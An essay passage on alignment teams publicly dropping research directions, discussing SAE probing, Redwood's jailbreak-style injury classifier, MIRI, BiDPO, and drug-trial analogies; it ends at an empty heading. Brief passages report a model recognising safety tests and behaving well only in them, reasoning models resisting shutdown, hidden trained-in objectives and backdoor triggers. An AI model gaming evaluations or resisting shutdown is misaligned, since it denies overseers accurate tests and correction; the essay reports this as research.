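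By then other researchers had made considerable progress on filters for language models. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks as practical and efficient safeguards, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledged that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. Useful filters were therefore achievable, despite Redwood's failure.

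However, the progress does not show that Redwood's own techniques were right. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether the injury paper had helped with Anthropic's classifiers, and learned that it had little influence. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, pointed out that developers now rely much more on language models to generate attacks, whereas Redwood relied on contractors. Redwood's test was also harder in one respect, because its attackers had software that showed them which words to change, which real attackers do not normally have.

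### When outsiders cannot examine the failure

Redwood published its paper, data and classifier, so other people could judge for themselves what had gone wrong. Outsiders had much less information about MIRI's failed project of 2017 to 2020.

MIRI's *2018 Update* described the project's aims in general terms. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a different foundation for optimisation that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but produce systems that people could understand and align. It also wanted to find out which parts of thinking could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into software. Its staff wrote programs, many of them in Haskell, to test their intuitions. MIRI did not intend to publish the technical details any time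 soon.

The project had no criterion for success that an outsider could have checked. MIRI judged its results by "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It acknowledged that, for the time being, people would have to recognise such progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. The new algorithms were not going to classify images any time soon. Still, morale was high, and nobody on the project expected the research to end soon.

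A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the work had "largely failed". He described a change in his and Yudkowsky's expectations but cited no particular experiment that had come out badly.

Soares could not tell whether implementation, difficulty or theory was to blame. The answer matters to anyone considering a similar project, because a better team might succeed with the same theory if the implementation was at fault, but would waste its time if the theory was.

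An outsider might reasonably have considered the project very hard, since it aimed to replace the foundation of modern machine learning in a few years with a fairly small staff. Its failure should then hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the theory, though many people's estimates were presumably low already. The leaders' loss of hope is some further evidence against the theory, because they had seen the work and had every reason to want it to succeed. But even they had not given up on the theory. According to MIRI (2020), many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope in it and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in the team's approach. They were also as pessimistic as before about most other people's approaches to alignment, so they had not stopped because they had found a better alternative.

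Because the work stayed mostly unpublished, other researchers could not do for MIRI what Redwood's readers had done for Redwood. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* said that in some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, or where and how it had failed. During a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a prospective donor asked which past projects had been justifiable failures and what they showed about future ones. An employee, giving a personal opinion, answered that "the research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. It is unclear whether this meant the work that began in 2017. Either way, the answer did not help to choose among Soares's three explanations, and the employee could not offer a comparison to help outsiders judge MIRI's future projects.

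### When the baseline improves

The result of a comparison can also depend on when it is made. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind worked on BiDPO, a method for training steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. BiDPO trains the vector on pairs of right and wrong answers, so that adding it makes the right answer more likely and subtracting it makes the wrong one more likely. The researchers used 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and hoped the vector would make Google's Gemini models more accurate in general.

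They compared BiDPO with two other methods that used the same 256 questions. One put the questions and their answers in the prompt as examples. The other was LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights. Google upgraded the Gemini 1.5 models during the project. The table shows how much each method improved the smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

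| Method | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| BiDPO vector | 16 | 17.6 |
| Examples in the prompt | 4 | 20 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 17.8 | at least 20 |

BiDPO did slightly better after the upgrade than before it, but it lost to the baselines because the upgraded model had become much better at learning from examples in its prompt. One of the team's internal clients at Google had strongly preferred the steered model, but after the upgrade strongly preferred one with written instructions. Turner and Kurzeja called the result "largely negative" in their 2025 announcement and said the project ended because BiDPO failed to beat the stronger baselines.

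In hindsight, the researchers thought the older model had been unusually bad at using examples, and that they might have saved a lot of time by noticing this earlier. BiDPO's early success partly reflected that weakness. Likewise, the later failure shows that prompting was the better choice for this purpose on the new version of Gemini, not that steering vectors have no effect.

Poor execution had also made BiDPO look better than it was. Before the upgrade, the vector seemed to improve performance on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, and the score on one part rose from 25% to 56%. The team later found that it had reversed the labels, so correct answers counted as wrong. It also came to doubt the quality of both datasets' multiple-choice questions, and thought the vector might have taught the model to exploit simple patterns in TruthfulQA. Mistakes can therefore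 help a useless method pass, as well as making a working method less likely to pass, as the invented example assumes.

Turner and Kurzeja remained interested in conditional steering, which applies a vector only in certain situations and might suit narrower problems. Turner also acknowledged that Greenblatt, who was sceptical of steering, had predicted the outcome better than Turner had. Someone would have to rerun the comparison to find out whether BiDPO beats prompting on a current model. Evidence from a related technique is not encouraging, since prompting still beat SAE steering in Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 experiments.

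### Stopping because time is short

A team can have good reason to stop working on a method even if its view of the method hasn't changed. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working, but only after ten years of research. If the team thinks it has a 50% chance of getting ten years, the chance that the method works in time is 15%. If the team later lowers its chance of getting ten years to 10%, the chance that the method works in time falls to 3%. Other work may then be a much better use of the team's time, even though it still thinks the method would have a 30% chance of working if given ten years.

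MIRI's next large change of direction was mostly of this kind. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than humans. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI thought technical work would probably not succeed in time unless policy could delay such systems.

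Policy work had also become more attractive to MIRI. After the release of ChatGPT, policymakers and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. MIRI's leaders still thought policy work was unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan they knew of. None of this is evidence about whether a particular alignment method works.

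In the update, MIRI also judged the research itself. It thought that the field, including its own staff, had made little progress relative to what was necessary, and that most researchers were avoiding the central difficulties. MIRI gave no new test results to support this. It continued doing research and planned to expand its research team, although Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at all at its present level of intelligence.

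Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, published a dissent in the update's footnotes. Thiergart agreed that communications and policy work could help in the short term, but argued that MIRI's longer-run comparative advantage lay in research, especially technical work that could support regulation. This argument is about what MIRI in particular was good at, so people could accept or reject it whatever they thought of alignment methods. By MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee was citing the technical governance team's work and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the main products of MIRI's recent funding.

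### Whether sparse probing was a fair test of SAEs

The same questions came up in March 2025, when Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, debated the DeepMind results with Neel Nanda. Marks accepted and welcomed the measurements, but he and Nanda disagreed about which idea the measurements were evidence against.

Nanda distinguished three early hopes for SAEs. They might discover things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, represent each concept crisply, and break down the model's activations without leaving out anything important. Nanda still thought SAEs were promising for discovery, and said the team had tested the other two hopes. If SAEs gave a crisp and complete set of concepts, the probes built on them should have worked better.

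Marks denied that this followed. A perfect SAE would turn a model's activations into latents that people can understand, without losing any information. Even then, a probe that used only a few of those latents might not generalise much better to out-of-distribution data than an ordinary linear probe. According to Marks, the experiment had really tested the idea that a classifier generalises better when it depends on a small number of sensible concepts. That idea could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly, and Marks had never thought the arguments for it very strong.

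In terms of the invented example, Marks was saying that sparse probing was close to an unsuitable test. Smith and colleagues had conceded part of this in their notes, saying they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should win. But Marks's argument does not apply to all of their evidence. They had also trained a probe on everything the SAE had kept, with no limit on the number of latents, and it still lost some accuracy on the out-of-distribution data. A perfect SAE would not have lost that information.

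Marks proposed a fairer version of the experiment, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the probe may use. The probe could then benefit from having parts that a person can understand, which is the one thing SAEs offer that linear probes do not. The DeepMind team had done something similar when it used SAEs to clean its data, but the cleaning also helped the linear probe.

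Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs was practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests. If linear probes could do this and SAEs could not, that counted against SAEs, whatever the reason.

This reply is a convincing reason not to use SAEs to detect harmful requests, but a less convincing reason to think they would fail elsewhere. Marks's later *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* explains why. It argues that standard machine learning is better suited than interpretability to any problem that researchers can readily detect from a model's behaviour. The DeepMind team had thousands of prompts that it could label as harmful or harmless, which is the kind of data that makes a linear probe work well.

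Marks thought interpretability would be most valuable where such data do not exist. For example, a model might be giving the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe. If the two answers are always the same in the available data, researchers can't use labelling to determine which one the model has learned to give, but they might be able to if they could see and alter the model's internal concepts. Another participant doubted that this problem would arise much in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting better data as they would into interpretability.

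### What a win for a simple baseline counts against

When a simple method does as well as an SAE, people may lower their opinion of SAEs or of interpretability as a whole. Marks thought researchers often chose the wrong one.

If SAEs reconstruct activations inaccurately, or if their latents have no clear meaning, they have failed at what they were designed to do. That is evidence against SAEs specifically, and anyone who had expected otherwise should think less of them. By contrast, when a simple baseline succeeds at a task, it shows that the task was easier than it had seemed, so an SAE's earlier success on it was less impressive. It also suggests that fewer problems require interpretability at all.

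How much weight each of these deserves depends on the baseline. Marks had helped run an auditing game in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs helped, but searching the training data for text with a similar meaning also worked well. Such a search does not look inside the model, so Marks thought its success counted almost entirely against the need for interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found flaws in their datasets by examining an ordinary probe. Marks thought this was arguably interpretability too, so most of the credit went to another way of looking inside a model rather than to SAEs.

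Marks counted the linear probe in the DeepMind experiment as a baseline from outside interpretability, because the team had used it only to sort prompts and had not tried to understand the direction it found in the activations. On this view, the probe's better performance should have made people less confident in interpretability in general, and Nanda's team had been too quick to treat the result as a problem with SAEs.

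One of Marks's own results had recently become less convincing in the same way. Marks and colleagues had developed a technique called SHIFT and tested it on short professional biographies. The task was to predict a person's profession without relying on gender, even though the two matched perfectly in the labelled training data. They used SAEs to find the parts of the model that seemed to respond to gender and switched them off. Marks later learned that deleting all the gendered words from the biographies and then training an ordinary classifier worked about as well.

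In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks took this baseline seriously even though deleting words would not work on many similar problems, because SHIFT might not work on them either. Until someone found a task on which SHIFT succeeded and deleting words failed, Marks would worry that SHIFT was only a fancy way of deleting words. Marks still thought the conceptual argument for the technique was sound, but the experiment no longer supported it as strongly.

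In the same post, Marks argues that an interpretability method should beat the best existing alternative, including any its inventors have not thought of. For the comparison to be fair, everyone should work with the same limited data and access. SHIFT was tested under such limits. Without them it would have lost, because a competitor could have collected biographies in which profession and gender did not match. Marks thought a fair comparison on an artificial problem was enough to show that an insight about a model was real, and treated whether the problem would ever arise in practice as a separate question.

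Redwood had already reached a broad conclusion like the one Marks was urging. After about a year of interpretability research, it became much more pessimistic about the field in late 2022, partly because almost any specific goal seemed to have an easier route that did not require detailed explanations of a model. In one later project, on detecting hidden triggers in a model as it runs, simple baselines beat the team's more sophisticated methods. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt could not attribute all of this to the field. Greenblatt thought that many of their mistakes in that period came from not being very good researchers. He thought their sense of which ideas were exciting was not necessarily bad, but they had poor instincts about how to prioritise the work and when to give up. As with the injury classifier, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the method and how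 much to the people using it.

Another participant in the discussion of the DeepMind notes largely agreed with Marks but did not want to dismiss interpretability. Simple methods that need no access to a model's internals can answer many questions about why a model behaves as it does, but they may stop being enough as models change. In that case, today's baseline results, like BiDPO's results, would be evidence only about the time when they were produced.

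### When many results point the same way

Nanda's main defence was that the change of view rested on many results together, and had never depended on the probing experiment alone.

With the invented numbers, one failure with weak execution lowers the estimate from 0.3 to 0.22. Four such failures, if they are independent, lower it to about 0.08, which is slightly further than a single failure on a good test with good execution. A team can therefore have good grounds for a decision even when every one of its experiments is open to objection.

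Four failures are much stronger evidence against a method than one if their causes are independent. If the same faulty SAEs caused all four, the later failures add little to the first. The same holds if all four tests are unsuitable for the same reason. This is close to the complaint of Marks, who was disappointed by how interpretability researchers chose practical tasks and thought they had often picked ones where interpretability was unlikely to offer a special advantage. Even many failures on such tasks would be weak evidence of how SAEs would do on better ones. The DeepMind evidence is more varied, since it also included unlearning, steering and defects that researchers had found without any practical task.

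Nanda agreed that the team could have chosen much better tasks and asked for suggestions, especially for tasks that involved understanding or debugging a model, partly because of Marks's auditing game. Marks accepted that many of Nanda's reasons were good, and concluded that how much people should change their view of SAEs depends on what they had hoped for. Many researchers had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model might be thinking, which they could then check for danger, so they had a great deal to revise. Marks had much less to revise, having only ever treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations into rough clusters.

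## How announcing a dead end saves and redirects effort

The main practical argument for deprioritization announcements is that they can spare other teams the months they would need to find out for themselves that a method is disappointing. This assumes that other teams would otherwise repeat the work, that they will see the announcement in time to change their plans, that it will tell them something they do not already know, and that they will use the time they save for something better.

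### A worked example

Suppose ten teams each plan to spend six months on the same method. The first team finishes and announces that the method failed, so the other nine cancel their projects. They save 9 × 6 = 54 team-months.

The risk is that the method works after all. In the earlier invented example, one failure on a good test lowered the chance of this from 0.3 to about 0.09. If all nine teams carried on, they would almost certainly discover a working method, so by stopping they give up a 0.09 chance of having one. Let V be the value of a working method, measured in team-months of other research. Carrying on is worthwhile only if

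0.09 × V > 54

which means that V must be more than 600 team-months, or 50 years of one team's work.

If two of the nine teams continue, the field still saves 42 team-months. Suppose each team would recognise a working method 80% of the time, and the teams' mistakes are independent. Both teams would then miss it only 4% of the time, so if the method does work, the field still has a 96% chance of finding out.

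| Teams that continue | Team-months saved | Chance of finding a working method | Value of V at which the last team is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 0 | |
| 1 | 48 | 0.072 | 83 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.086 | 417 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.089 | 2,083 |

If a working method is worth 500 team-months, two teams should continue and a third should not. An announcement that persuades all nine to stop would then do some harm, even though stopping is better than having all nine carry on. (If the teams share a faulty tool, their mistakes are not independent, and a second team adds less than the table suggests.)

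The figure of 54 team-months is also an upper limit. Perhaps only six of the nine teams would have gone ahead, four of those would hear the news in time, and three would find it convincing. If those three were already two months into their projects, they would save 12 team-months between them, which is still far more than it takes to write an announcement.

### Whether other teams would repeat the work

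In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2013) model firms that waste time on dead ends their rivals have already found. Two firms start on a risky line of research, such as a new type of drug, that may be a dead end. A second line offers a smaller but certain reward. Each firm sees its rival's successes, because the rival patents them, but not its rival's failures or current work. A firm that discovers the dead end does best to switch quietly to the safe line, because it has that line to itself as long as its rival stays on the dead end.

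The rival meanwhile learns a little from the silence. If the risky line were good, the other firm would probably have patented something by now. In the model, a firm that has found nothing and heard nothing after t months believes that the line is good with probability

μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt)

where μ₀ is its initial estimate and λ is the rate at which the other firm makes discoveries. Akcigit and Liu chose values to resemble the pharmaceutical industry, with μ₀ at 17% and the faster firm's λ at 0.065 per month. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's estimate has fallen to about 6%, and it gives up on the risky line. Sometimes it is wrong to do so, because the line is good and the faster firm simply hasn't found anything yet. Secrecy therefore keeps some firms on bad projects for too long and drives others off good ones too early.

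With these values, the two firms together spend an average of 14.9 years researching the risky line for each successful drug. If they shared their failures, they would need 11 years, and the average cost would fall from $499 million to $382 million. A firm that repeats a dead end its rival already knows about wastes an average of 9.6 months if it is the slower firm and 11.4 months if it is the faster one. Secrecy destroys 12% to 13% of the value the firms could have created together. These numbers come from a calibrated example, not from measurements of real firms, so they show how large the waste could be under the model's assumptions.

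The firms in the model hide their dead ends even when they gain almost nothing by it. A net return of $1 on the safe line is enough to keep them silent, at a total loss of $19.3 million. Akcigit and Liu show that a mediator could fix this by making each firm pay its rival for proof of a dead end. With $10 million at stake on the safe line, payments of $4.7 million to the slower firm and $1.8 million to the faster one would recover about $22 million. They offered the scheme as a theoretical exercise and did not suggest that it was practical.

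Alignment teams have less reason than the firms in the model to hide a dead end. A safety team gains little when another laboratory wastes a year, and may lose if the problem they share goes unsolved as a result. The DeepMind team even invited other researchers to join it in its new work, which is the opposite of what those firms would do. But alignment researchers still compete for credit and jobs, and announcing a dead end takes more effort than staying silent.

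At least four groups tested SAE probes at around the same time: the DeepMind team, Kantamneni and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Apollo Research. An earlier announcement might have spared some of them the work. But the repetition was useful, because Anthropic's more favourable result led Kantamneni's group to build a stronger baseline. Smith and colleagues also relied on the agreement between groups when they decided to change direction, so their case would have been weaker if the first disappointing result had stopped everyone else.

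Repeating an experiment is also cheaper in alignment research than in medicine. By published estimates, a phase II drug trial costs between $13 million and $80 million, while a small team can repeat a probing experiment with a free model and free SAEs. The field therefore loses less when a second team checks a result, and the second team may find a mistake in the first team's work.

### Whether they see it in time and act on it

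Drug developers respond to each other's failures. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each pairing one drug with one disease. Phase II is the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared how often firms abandoned a project in the two quarters after a competitor announced a failure with how often they abandoned projects of the same age, aimed at the same disease, when they had received no such news.

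| The competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate at which firms abandoned their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no significant change |

Similar drugs fail for similar reasons, so firms may have been reacting to their own bad results. But when Krieger repeated the analysis on projects too young to have finished their own trials, the results were much the same. Some firms also gave a competitor's failure as their reason for stopping. In 2018, Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug.

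Most firms still carried on. On average, a firm abandoned a project in only 1.2% of quarters, so even if that rate doubled, more than 97% of projects would continue past the end of the quarter. Krieger estimated that if firms had been unable to learn from competitors using the same mechanism, they would have abandoned 129 fewer projects, about 5% of the total, and run trials for an extra 1,683 project-quarters, at a cost of more than $2 billion. The estimate assumes that firms would have started the same projects either way. It does not show that they were right to stop, since some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

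These firms almost certainly heard the news, because drug companies have to register their trials in public databases and report many failures to investors, and commercial services track the announcements. Alignment researchers have no comparable system. Smith and colleagues published their results as informal notes, which probably reached people who already followed SAE research more reliably than students about to start on it. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, a study of biotechnology projects, concluded that even drug companies pay too little attention to less conspicuous failures.

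News can also arrive too late to matter. Firms showed no clear response to a competitor's phase II failure when their own projects were already in phase III, the larger trials that follow. Krieger attributes this to firms trusting their own data more as they collect more of it. An alignment team halfway through an SAE project is in a similar position because it has results of its own and less time left to save.

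How strongly a team should react depends on how closely its project resembles the one that failed. For a team that planned to detect harmful requests with SAEs, the DeepMind result was like the failure of a drug with the same mechanism for the same disease. For a team using SAEs to investigate strange behaviour in a model, it was more like a failure in a different disease, which drug companies reacted to much less. Drug developers can look up a drug's mechanism and target disease, but nobody has a comparable classification of alignment methods, so researchers have to judge for themselves how far a failure on one task applies to another.

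Krieger also found that firms responded less to failures in other diseases when many competitors were still testing the same mechanism, perhaps because the firms were waiting for more results. Alignment teams could also wait, but only if another team continues the work.

### What an announcement adds to a null result

By March 2025, anyone who followed the subject closely could already have read that SAEs did badly at probing, unlearning and steering. DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment added one more failure, and would have saved these readers very little time if DeepMind had published it alone.

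The team also gave its view of the evidence as a whole, including its worry that SAEs had few clear successes. A paper about one task cannot show this shortage. That takes a survey of the whole field, which a team that has spent a long time looking for successes is well placed to do.

The notes also saved readers from trying some obvious fixes, such as retraining the SAEs on conversations, which the team had already tried without closing the gap. Researchers often leave such attempts out of a paper because they have little to say about each one, but another team could easily spend weeks repeating them.

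A team can also report how productive its research has been, which no single experiment measures. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the year the DeepMind team had spent mostly on SAEs. The team had hoped to find a readable description of any activation, but felt that it had learned little about whether this was possible in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential Anthropic paper on SAEs. It had designed SAEs that rebuilt activations more accurately, but did not know how accurate they needed to be. It thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress this way, and that it had learned much more from practical tasks. This account is useful to another team planning a year of similar work, even if that team would run completely different experiments.

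The drawback is that outsiders cannot rerun a team's judgement the way they can rerun an experiment. They may also count the same evidence twice, because DeepMind's decision rested partly on published studies. A reader who already lost confidence in SAEs because of those studies should not lose the same amount again on hearing that DeepMind found them persuasive. Only the team's own experiments, unpublished experience and reasoning are new to that reader. Smith and colleagues made it easier to separate the new evidence from the old by naming the studies they relied on.

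### Whether the freed effort goes somewhere better

Every saved team-month is a gain in the worked example, but the actual benefit depends on how the team uses the time. The DeepMind team thought researchers should spend more time on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. The auditing game that Marks helped run is one example. The team argued that researchers make faster progress when they get this kind of feedback. It wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five, in case very capable AI arrived early.

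DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. Nanda (2025) used the same example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The example shows a simple method solving an urgent problem, but it was another company's work, so it is little evidence of what DeepMind gained by changing its own priorities.

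One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The objection has some force, because the DeepMind team itself could not rule out that more ambitious interpretability would succeed with enough time. But famous successes are a biased sample because failed projects are forgotten, and a field that funded every project without a clear use would also fund many that led nowhere.

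*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the DeepMind team measures success. Researchers compare methods that look inside a model with methods that don't, even though looking inside takes extra effort. Projects then survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. If that is right, researchers who leave a slow line of work may move to one where results are easier to show. The team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For instance, a researcher who claims to know why a model behaves deceptively should be able to predict which small change to the prompt will stop it. This works for claims that lead to a prediction someone can test today, but it helps less with ideas that will take years to produce one.

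The freed teams may also all move to the same topic. Krieger warned that firms that learn from each other can crowd into some areas and abandon others, which may be sensible for each firm but leaves the industry with too little variety. If nine teams leave SAEs for the same fashionable topic, they will soon duplicate each other's work again. The DeepMind team's advice that researchers choose problems by comparative advantage would reduce this risk if the researchers have different strengths.

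### What the DeepMind team did next

In March 2025, the team had plans for model diffing, deceptive models and reasoning models. It also thought linear probes could monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. This idea led to the clearest practical result, the company's use of probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

Work on model diffing originally aimed to find what differs inside two versions of a model. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* instead describes simple AI agents that look for differences in how two models behave. Earlier comparisons used a fixed set of prompts, which can miss rare differences. The new agents write their own prompts, follow up anything suspicious and check whether the difference is real. The team reports that even very simple agents reliably found interesting differences.

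The team then looked at where a model's behaviour comes from. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want. The researchers took a version of Gemini after only the first stage and gave it the standard fine-tuning. Google DeepMind reported in its next update that most of the safety-relevant properties they examined seemed to come from these two stages, not from reinforcement learning. This surprised the team, which warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. In a follow-up, Engels and colleagues considered the obvious response of filtering the fine-tuning examples.

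Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash particular traits and values by training it on specially written documents. Researchers also use such documents to give a model a hidden goal for others to find, so the project is related to the team's earlier interest in deliberately deceptive models. This project, however, aims to improve a model's character rather than study a bad one.

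The team also investigated why some reasoning models resist being shut down, and tested its explanations by looking for small prompt changes that would stop the resistance. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reviewed two years of work by Google DeepMind's wider safety team and listed research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out, among the highlights. Their impression was that this research had helped change the field's view that such reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They also said that the wider team now put more emphasis on getting its methods into Google's products.

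Interest in reading activations continued. The company still put some effort into SAEs, releasing the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in December 2025. In 2026 Nanda and collaborators introduced WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions for testing how well a tool can translate a model's intermediate steps into text. Nanda also wrote about whether people can follow the reasoning of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that revises its text over many steps. But Nanda publishes some work in a personal capacity, so these posts are an imperfect guide to how the team spent its time.

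Nobody can observe what the team would have produced if it had kept its old priorities. Krieger had data on thousands of drug projects and could compare those that had received bad news with those that had not. There is only one DeepMind interpretability team, and it has not published how many months of work it moved from SAEs to each new subject. The models it could study and the company's interest in practical tools also changed at the same time, among other things, and some of the later projects might have happened anyway. By December 2025 the team believed that its new approach had "already shown itself to be more promising". It knew both kinds of work well, but it was judging its own decision, and it could compare the new results only with what it expected from further SAE research.

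## Whether announcing is a norm, and what encourages or discourages it

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members prefer to follow it on two conditions: they expect most of the others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they believe most of the others think they ought to (a normative expectation). Queueing is an example, since many people who wait their turn in an orderly shop would push forward if everyone else were pushing. Someone who would follow a rule whatever other people did or thought is acting on habit or personal conviction.

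The rule for announcements would be roughly that a team that drops a substantial line of work should say so publicly and explain why. Showing that this is a norm in alignment research would require finding out whether researchers expect it of other teams, think others expect it of them, and would be less willing to do it without those expectations. No survey seems to have asked them. That leaves only indirect evidence from how often teams make announcements and how people respond.

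### How common announcements are

The clearest cases from 2025 both come from Google DeepMind: the SAE notes in March, and Turner and Kurzeja's account of why they ended the BiDPO project. The interpretability team explained its new priorities at greater length in December. Nothing from 2026 is quite as clear. Shlegeris and Greenblatt talked frankly about Redwood's failures in January 2026, but Redwood had moved on from those projects years before. Including Redwood's 2022 reassessment and MIRI's statements of 2020 and 2024, three organisations have made about half a dozen announcements in six years. All three are well established, and their researchers often write for the same few online forums.

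There are probably many smaller announcements that are hard to find. For example, one researcher said in a comment under the DeepMind notes that they had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work, including model evaluations. The researcher gave a reason for the change, but few people outside the discussion would see the comment.

The share of dropped work that gets announced can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody can count the work that was abandoned silently. Six announcements would make announcing the usual practice if the field dropped ten substantial lines of work in those six years, but would cover only 3% of the decisions if it dropped 200.

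An anonymous survey can partly get around this problem. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, asked 316 scientists, many of them psychologists, whether they had lost confidence in any of their own published findings, and 44% said they had. The researchers asked those scientists to describe one case each, and only 17% of the cases described were a matter of public record.

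The survey was part of the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which also invited psychologists to state in print that they had lost confidence in one of their own findings because of mistakes they had made. The organisers received 13 statements. About 12% of the survey's respondents had a qualifying case, so the organisers thought that hundreds or even thousands of other researchers could have submitted one. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through social media and mailing lists, and losing confidence in a finding is different from leaving a line of research. Still, if alignment researchers behave at all similarly, most of their changes of mind never become public.

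### Signs of approval

LessWrong is a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish, and its moderators "curate" a small share of posts to bring them to more readers. They curated the DeepMind notes. The moderator who explained the choice liked that the team had reported negative results and described a deeper change of mind in response. The moderator added that the team also seemed to have judged well how far to change its mind.

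A later reviewer also praised Redwood's critical reassessment of its injury classifier, calling the post "great" partly because Redwood had not insisted on presenting its research in a positive light. The post made the reviewer hopeful that people who overstate a result can say "oops", learn and move on. The reviewer also believed that Redwood had not made a similar mistake since, so the correction seems to have increased their trust in the organisation.

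One reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* admired the "impressive epistemic humility" it must have taken for such a prestigious group to change course. Another, who had hoped for some time that MIRI would make this change, called the decision humble and very useful. That reader might have been less impressed by an equally candid announcement of a decision they disliked.

Praise for announcements is only weak evidence that researchers are expected to make them. People seldom praise a researcher for doing what everyone is supposed to do, such as citing sources, so the warmth of these reactions suggests that announcements are still unusual. Criticism of teams that stay silent would be better evidence, but there is only a little of it. The 2023 *shallow review* complained that researchers did not know what others had abandoned or why, but it did not accuse any particular team of failing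 in a duty, and the complaint implies that its writers had not come to expect announcements. For now, announcing seems to be an admired practice of a few teams but not yet a social norm, mainly because so few people have reason to expect it of others.

### What holds researchers back

Rohrer and colleagues asked the scientists who had kept their loss of confidence private to give their reasons. They could choose more than one.

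| Reason for not disclosing | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| Unnecessary, because the finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

The most common reason should matter less for a deprioritization announcement. A scientist who disowns a finding has to be fairly sure something is wrong with it, but a team can announce a move to other work while still quite uncertain about the old method, as the DeepMind team did. Co-authors may matter more, because a whole team may have built its reputation on a line of work and its members may not agree about dropping it. The DeepMind researchers disagreed about how much weight to give their main experiment.

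Writing an announcement also takes time. Rohrer and colleagues point out that scientists who correct old work have less time for new work, and that others are less likely to see corrections as real contributions. The DeepMind team saved time by publishing informal notes and including unfinished experiments. A doctoral student who needs papers to graduate has less freedom to do this.

No public data show whether announcements cost alignment teams any funding. The risk presumably depends on who pays. A team inside a company has to convince its managers, while a nonprofit may depend on donors who gave money for the project it now wants to drop. Silence can also put donors off. In 2025, a prospective donor asked about MIRI's past failures and wanted to hear more about them before deciding whether to give.

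Staff can lose out as well. The reader who had been hoping for MIRI's change of strategy wondered whether its employees could adapt to the new plan's policy work and outreach, since MIRI had perhaps hired many of them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment. Such people, and their future employers, learn from an announcement that their old speciality has become less valuable to the organisation. But the decision itself causes most of this harm, even if the organisation tells nobody else.

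### Whether admitting failure harms a reputation

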